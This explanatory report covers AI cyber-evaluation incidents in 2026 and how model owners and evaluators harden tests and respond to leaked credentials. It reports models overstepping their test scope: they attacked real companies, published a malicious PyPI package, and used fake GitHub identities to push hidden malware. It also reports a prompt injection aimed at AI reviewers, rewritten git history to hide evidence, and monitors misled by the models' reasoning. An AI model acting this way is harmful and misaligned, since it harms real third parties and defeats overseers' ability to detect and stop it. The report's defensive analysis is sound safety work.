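Unlike a bank, which can't turn its regulator away, an AI company chooses which evaluators to admit. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from September that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An evaluator that could lose its access might hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if its contract allows it.

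Embedded assessors also create a security risk, because a thief who steals an assessor's login may get almost as much access as one who steals an employee's. METR works with both companies, so a break-in there could expose the secrets of both. An assessor's login therefore needs the same limits as a contractor's.

### The test range that was connected to the internet

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic started checking its own tests on 23 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs where it might have been able to reach the internet. The six runs made up three incidents, all in test environments built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models.

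The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it was connected to the internet. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

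In the first incident, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on the intended machine, so it looked elsewhere and found the real company's website. It attacked that company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

The second incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and PyPI. Mythos found setup instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. If it registered a package under that name, the company's computers would install whatever code it contained. (This is much like registering a package name that a coding model has invented.)

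Mythos needed a PyPI account to register the package, and the account required an email address. Many email providers required a phone number, so Mythos looked for one and tried to get money to pay for it, including by searching for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked, opened an account and published the malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and its scanner leaked login details that Mythos used to get into the company's database.

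Early in the run, Mythos wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

In the third incident, the machine that an internal research model was targeting shut down after 24 hours, as configured. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a real company's application. It later identified the company as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

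The models exploited weak passwords, pages that required no password and other well-known weaknesses, none of which took advanced hacking. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

### What Anthropic changed in September

Anthropic's longer study, published on 9 September, was less reassuring. It added a fourth incident from January 2026, which the July search had missed. Anthropic found it while collecting transcripts for METR to review, so arranging an outside investigation helped even before METR had published anything.

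In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had set it up incorrectly. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run. Unable to stop, it looked for other routes, found an outside party's machine, got administrator access with a password from a file, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

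Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which by then covered seven runs, and nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no other cases like these, though the reviewer was itself a Claude model and could share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

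The September study also revised several details. PyPI had removed the package in less than an hour, and Anthropic now believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. The damage therefore seems smaller than it first did. The Opus 4.7 incident looks worse, because the model had also deleted a user's account.

In July, Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model, which was internal, stopped by itself. When researchers replayed the run from just before that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been mostly luck.

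### Fake identities in a British test

AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, although it had deliberately connected its models to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the models needed to download tools and that a human attacker would also have internet access. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

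In the most serious case, Mythos failed to get into the simulated network and searched online for another route. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it mistook two unconnected software developers for targets because keywords and network names happened to match. It then sent their open-source project a pull request (a proposed code change) that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware.

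Mythos created several fake GitHub accounts to get the change accepted. One posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. Mythos also emailed the developers under false names and hid a prompt injection in the pull request for any AI assistant that might review it. When another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, Mythos claimed this was an accident and replaced the code with a different malicious version. The Record adds that Mythos rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and timed further fake endorsements to look independent.

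The project's maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

One Mythos run also left its GitHub login in a public place and offered to work with other agents on the same exercise. Later runs found and used accounts and files left behind in this way.

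In a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet services, solving four CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated programs), and put a malicious server online. The server was meant to attack a machine in the exercise but failed because it used a connection port that no ordinary computer would contact.

AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic going through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the exercise itself, so the activity had gone on for up to three days.

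### Comparing the two cases

| | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Accidental, and the prompt denied that it existed | Deliberate |
| Limits stated in the prompt | None on where to look for the flag | No instruction to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people |
| Runs affected | 7 known | 10 of 122 |
| Most serious result | Intrusions into real companies | Malicious code that a maintainer refused |
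| How it came to light | A search of old transcripts, up to about seven months later | A security alert within about three days |

At AISI, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had 44 runs between them and no incidents. If Mythos and Sol were equally likely to go out of bounds, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but some Mythos runs used accounts that earlier runs had left for them. The task was also set up wrongly in some runs, so it appeared to have no permitted solution. Mythos was probably the riskier model, but 21% is a poor guide to how often it would go out of bounds in another test.

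Anthropic's first search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet, and nobody has published how many of them could. The rate among those that could may have been much higher, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's tests were thousands of times safer than AISI's.

In both cases, the models wrote and spread malicious code because it seemed like a way to complete the exercise. Neither Irregular nor AISI wanted them to, and no outside attacker had steered them. The usual limits on a key would have made no difference, because the models did their damage through the internet, not the key.

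### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment means how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.) This view had a reasonable basis, since the prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, hacking was the assigned task, and simulations often include realistic details. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, took a similar view of the British case. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that the models attacked real targets with internet access on and classifiers off.

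By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It had also identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, where a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness, where a model causes harm to finish a narrow task.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the output of each step in the PyPI run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

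Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with small changes to see what would have stopped the models.

| Model | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added strong hints that the internet was real | It mentioned this far more often (88% of the time instead of about 11%) but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Stated plainly that a host was on the public internet | It always dropped its original route, but looked for a simulated one 22% of the time |
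| Mythos 5 | Repeated the limits of the task just before its next action | It stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Repeated the limits three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target forbidding access | It acted against the target 23% of the time instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the operator forbidding access | It never acted against the target |
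| Internal research model | Offered a way to end the task without penalty when its target went down | It ended the task every time |

These results come from replays that started partway through a run, with another model imitating the computers' responses, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real test. The differences between the rows are more informative. Clear instructions and a way out worked much better than hints, which suggests that better test design would have prevented a lot of the harm.

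The models' own faults matter too, since different models behave very differently in the same set-up. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models took these actions only when their reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the exercise was in fact simulated, it is harder to know what they would do to real targets.

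Part of the explanation may be how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. It tried a version with extra training on impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that this training made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now considers the choice a mistake. The finding goes against Anthropic's own interests, which makes it more believable.

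AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate studies of the British incident on 23 October, and both were harsher still. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that it hadn't seen in its own tests. When researchers replayed the run from a point before the attack, Mythos began the attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

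A warning in Mythos's own notes that real people could be harmed reduced its attack rate from 83% to 13%, but only if it came before the attack began. Once the attack had begun, Mythos stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic calls this momentum, because Mythos kept treating its own progress notes as evidence that the plan was sound.

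Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports AISI's finding that telling Mythos its target was a real person outside the exercise didn't make attacks less frequent. This seems to conflict with the drop from 83% to 13%. The two teams may have worded their warnings differently or given them at different stages. Evaluators shouldn't rely on a warning alone until someone works out why the results differ.

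Both explanations are therefore partly right, and an owner can act on them separately. Test designers can remove internet access within a week, but retraining a model takes months and might not work. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents whatever the models were like.

### More capable models by December

The models in Anthropic's July account got in through basic weaknesses, but newer models can do much more. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was well secured and had no deliberate way in, so the models found their own through original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the July incident, had never taken over this network.

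No defenders responded to the attack in the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. This makes the result somewhat weaker evidence than a break-in at a real company would be. Still, if a model like this attacked a real company by mistake, strong passwords and up-to-date software might not keep it out.

These tests are also becoming cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt, so a hundred attempts would cost roughly $17,000. Small evaluators can afford that but may have nobody to watch the runs overnight.

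AISI had reviewed its security after July, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes, and the setup error still gave the models access that nobody intended. There is no indication that the models used it against anyone outside the test, but an owner should expect some tests to be set up wrongly even at a careful organisation.

### A checklist for owners and evaluators

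These precautions are for models that can run code or use a network. If a safeguards-off model can only answer a tester's typed questions, it can't attack anyone by itself, and the owner mainly has to worry about what the tester does with the answers.

Most of the steps below follow the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to those rules. The order of the steps matters because each one limits the damage if an earlier one fails.

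1. **Verify the isolation before every run.** The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API key should be stored where the model can't reach it. Someone should try to contact an outside address from every machine in the exercise, including the targets. The internal research model got out through its targets, so a check of its starting machine alone would have missed the problem. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model itself try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

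2. **State the scope as instructions, and check that the task can be solved within it.** The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false, and a model that discovers this may decide that the internet is simulated. The fictional company's name should not belong to a real one. An evaluator should also confirm that the target is running and that a permitted solution exists, since models that can't complete a task often start looking elsewhere.

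3. **Watch the run live.** Mythos 5 chose its PyPI plan within its first 70 actions and published the package about 1,300 actions later, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to stop it. Ordinary hacking classifiers are little use here, because they would flag the exercise itself. The monitor needs the list of permitted targets, and it should end the run as soon as the model contacts anything else.

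4. **Name who can stop a run.** At least one person should be on duty, with the authority to end a test without asking the model's owner first. The owner should be able to cut off the API key independently. The model also needs a working command to give up, and someone should test that command beforehand. Opus 4.6 tried to stop eight times in the course of its run, without success.

5. **Review the transcripts afterwards.** A monitor can be misled by the model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Reviewers should therefore check transcripts both ways, and compare them with network logs, which don't depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

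The first step, cutting off internet access, reduces realism the most. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model tested offline may seem less dangerous than it is. Evaluators can reduce this problem by loading the necessary tools and documents in advance. If a test needs a live connection, they can allow a short list of addresses, although a site such as GitHub is a poor choice because anyone can publish there. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access instead of allowing it by default.

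Stopping tests altogether also carries risks. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its work about two months later. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had restarted them by 31 August. A company that releases a model during such a pause may know less about what the model can do than it would have before the incident. Owners should therefore agree on these precautions with evaluators well before a release, while there is still time to fix a badly built test.

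## Responding when access has leaked or been abused

Some credentials will leak despite every precaution, and the damage then depends largely on how quickly and carefully the owner responds. One recent example, which didn't involve AI models, comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A contractor turned off the GitHub feature that blocks uploads containing keys, then put agency passwords and cloud keys in a public repository. The repository stayed public for almost six months, until KrebsOnSecurity (2026) alerted CISA on 15 May 2026. CISA later published an account of its response, including what went wrong.

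### Seven steps and the reasons for their order

1. **Revoke the credential.** Until the owner does this, an attacker can keep adding to the damage. The owner should also cancel any training jobs started with the credential and revoke any new keys it created, because these may survive the revocation.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Many systems delete old logs automatically, so each day of delay can destroy a day of evidence. Ideally, one person stops the deletion while another revokes the key.
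3. **List everything the credential could reach.** This tells the investigators which logs to read. The list should come from the permissions on the server, since a contractor's key may open more than the contractor's job required.
4. **Establish what anyone did with it.** The logs may show which models an attacker queried and what they answered.
5. **Check everything it could have changed.** The owner should do this even if the logs show nothing, because they may be incomplete.
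6. **Notify those affected.** By this stage the owner can tell people what happened to their information. Anyone who can protect themselves at once, such as by changing a password, should hear earlier, and legal deadlines may also arrive before the investigation ends.
7. **Restore the service.** An owner that does this too early may put an altered model or prompt back in front of users.

CISA followed roughly this order, according to its account, which HSToday reprinted as *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident*. The agency saved a copy of the repository for analysis, took its development environment offline, and removed the contractor's access. It also replaced every credential in the environments the contractor administered, including those that hadn't leaked. But CISA had no plan for a GitHub or cloud leak, so it lost time writing one.

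An owner should also decide in advance what to do with a suspect model during the investigation. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks. Meanwhile, a hospital might return to the last approved version of its letter-writing model, or have doctors write the letters themselves.

Brennen also recommends guidance on when to watch an attacker and when to cut them off. Leaving a stolen key active might reveal who has it, but with a private model this is rarely worth the risk, because the owner can't take back any answer the thief receives.

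### Why deleting the exposed file doesn't revoke the key

Deleting a file that contains a leaked key from GitHub does not disable the key, because the server checks only whether the key is valid. The key may also remain in the project's Git history, which stores earlier versions of the files, so GitGuardian advises deciding beforehand who will search that history.

Attackers find leaked keys quickly partly because GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories. Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that criminals monitor this feed.

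Apostol reports in *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys in Public GitHub Repository, Report Says* that CISA's cloud keys stayed valid for another 48 hours after the repository went offline. Five days after the alert, Ayrey found that another leaked key still gave full access to all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations. Anyone holding that key could also have taken over the system that builds the software. CISA said its connections with partners made the keys slow to replace. An owner can avoid some of this delay by recording which programs use each key and practising a replacement.

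### Damage that outlasts the key

A model version that an attacker fine-tuned with a leaked key stays in the owner's account after the key stops working. The attacker may no longer be able to query it, but an employee could mistake it for a colleague's work and deploy it. The owner should list every version and training job created since the exposure began and ask employees to identify their own. It should isolate the rest but keep them, because the training examples may show what the attacker wanted.

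To check a shared prompt, the owner needs to compare it with an approved copy stored where the leaked credential couldn't edit it. A program should do the comparison, since a person can easily miss an invisible character or a missing "not". To check a model, the owner can compare its files' hashes with the provenance record. The owner should also check which tools the model can use and which version the live service requests.

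Customers of a fine-tuning service usually can't calculate these hashes because the provider keeps the weights. They can still check the job history and run the same tests on the current version and one from before the exposure. If there is no trusted record, the safest choice is to return to a version from before the first day of exposure.

The owner should keep the leaked key's conversations as evidence but exclude them from training data.

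The owner can't take back confidential text once a model has revealed it. Changing passwords or reference codes makes some of it useless, but a patient's diagnosis can't be changed. If the logs include the model's answers, the owner can see which patients to warn. If they don't, an earlier test with planted markers can help estimate how much the model might have revealed, but not what an attacker obtained.

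Brennen also recommends procedures for reproducing incidents and chain-of-custody instructions for the affected systems and data. The owner should record who handles each log and saved model. A model can respond differently to the same request, so investigators may need to repeat an attacker's request many times to reproduce the behaviour.

### An invented case: 30 days and 40 models

Suppose an airline discovers that a key has been public for 30 days. Anyone with the key could query 40 private models and train three of them, including the coding model that the airline's developers use. They could also edit the system prompt of another model, the customer assistant.

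After revoking the key, cancelling the training jobs started with it and stopping log deletion, the airline compares the assistant's prompt with the approved version. It does this check first because customers are relying on the assistant now and the comparison takes only a few minutes. If the prompt has changed, the airline saves the altered version and restores the approved one. If the two match, an attacker could still have changed the prompt on day 3 and changed it back on day 10, so the airline also needs the prompt's history.

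The airline next turns to the three models that someone with the key could train, starting with the coding model because its mistakes can spread into other software. Someone with the key could only query the other 36 models. The airline reads the logs for those, starting with the models trained on the most confidential data.

Different records answer different questions:

| Question | Where to look | If request logs go back only 14 days |
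|---|---|---|
| Who used the key, and when? | Request logs with times and network addresses | Unknown for days 1 to 16 |
| What did the models reveal? | Stored prompts and answers | Unknown for days 1 to 16 |
| How heavily did anyone use each model? | Daily billing totals | Known for all 30 days, but only as totals |
| Did anyone retrain a model? | Job history and the list of versions | Known if the airline keeps these longer and the key couldn't delete them |
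| Did anyone edit the prompt? | The prompt's change log | Known only if this log goes back further |
| Which version did people use? | Deployment records | Known only if these go back further |

With 14 days of request logs, the airline has records for days 17 to 30 if it stops deleting logs on day 30. If it stops three days later, it will have records for only 11 days of the exposure.

Misuse is possible even if the surviving logs show nothing suspicious. If a thief used the key on one day, and each of the 30 days was equally likely, there is a 53% chance (16 in 30) that the logs for that day are missing. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers often try a key soon after it appears.

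Billing totals help a little in detecting abuse. If a confidential model normally handles 2 million tokens a day, a jump to 9 million would be a strong sign of misuse. But a thief who extracted one fact using 500 tokens would add only 0.025% to the day's total, too little for anyone to notice.

The airline can therefore say that it found no unauthorised use on days 17 to 30 and has no request records for days 1 to 16. It can't say that nobody misused the key. For the most confidential models, it should assume a thief could have obtained anything the models would output.

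Suppose the job history contains a version of the coding model that no employee recognises, and the deployment records show that developers used it from day 12 to day 20. The airline has to find all the code the model wrote in those nine days, then every product and release that includes it. If its tools don't label code written by the model, it has to review every change from that period. It then needs to replace the suspect code, rebuild the products and warn anyone who installed them. If the model ran as a coding agent, the airline should also treat the developers' computers as compromised.

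### Telling a good response from a poor one

A reviewer can start by measuring the time from the first alert to revocation. The count should begin when the alert is sent, even if nobody reads it. xAI's first key was still active 59 days after the first alert. CISA's response looks slower counted this way than from when KrebsOnSecurity got in touch, because nine automated alerts from GitGuardian had already gone unanswered. By contrast, the AI Security Institute stopped its test runs within an hour of discovering its own incident.

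In its account, CISA calls its first actions "swift and comprehensive". A table showing when each credential stopped working would be more informative, because an organisation can act quickly on some credentials and forget others.

The reviewer should also find out whether the alert reached someone who could revoke the key. GitGuardian's researcher emailed the CISA contractor and used a platform meant for reporting software flaws before turning to a journalist. CISA admitted that its reporting channels were unclear. A company can test its own channels by sending a harmless report and timing how long it takes to reach the right person.

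A claim of "no evidence of misuse" needs the most scrutiny. In May, while it was still replacing leaked keys, CISA said there was no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data. This was weak evidence at that stage. Its later account is stronger because CISA says it analysed its logs and found no use of the credentials outside its own environments. But the account doesn't give the dates those logs cover, and CISA added more logging during the response.

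A reviewer should ask for the first and last dates in the logs and a list of the systems they cover. The reviewer should also ask whether someone with the leaked credential could have deleted entries, and whether the logs include successful requests as well as failed ones.

### Official guidance on AI incidents

The main American guidance on responding to cyberattacks is *SP 800-61r3*, which NIST (2025) published for organisations of all kinds. It makes incident response part of everyday risk management, but it isn't specific to AI.

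NIST and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plan to add AI guidance. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from their misuse or malfunction. A leaked model key can lead to both because a thief might extract training data and then use the model to attack someone else. The paper's working definition of an attack on AI includes events that "imminently" endanger a system's confidentiality, so a leaked key that still works probably counts even if nobody has used it.

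Plans for new guidance on AI incidents were at an early stage in May 2026. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking which incidents would justify it. CISA (2025) has a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. For now, a model's owner has to supplement the general guidance with its own checks on models and prompts.

### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

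The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. That report can have gaps if the developer states what is missing. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They keep their records for at least five years.

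| Who has to report | What they report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that signed the EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Applies |
| The same developers | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Applies |
| The same developers | A death | 10 days | Applies |
| The same developers | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Applies |
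| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Serious harm, including some breaches of rights | Set by the AI Act | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US listed companies | A cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after deciding that it does | Applies |
| US defence contractors with security clearance | Cyber incidents | 72 hours | Applies |
| US critical infrastructure companies | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours | Not yet in force |

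*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the dates for high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to assess job applicants. The EU postponed these rules in July 2026. Even when they apply, a leaked key alone probably won't trigger them, because the definition of a serious incident in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* requires actual harm or a breach of rights. A leak of patients' records might qualify, and it could also trigger the EU's separate data protection law, which an owner should check immediately.

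The American incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure has been delayed several times. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final version was still under White House review on 11 November. Federal civilian agencies already have to report cyber incidents, and CISA encourages other organisations to do so. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* describes the existing duties of listed companies and defence contractors, which will continue alongside the new rule.

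If the airline in the hypothetical case is a publicly traded American company, it has to decide whether the leak matters to investors, even though 16 days of request logs are missing. State laws and contracts may also require it to notify customers or business partners, so its lawyers should join the response on the first day.
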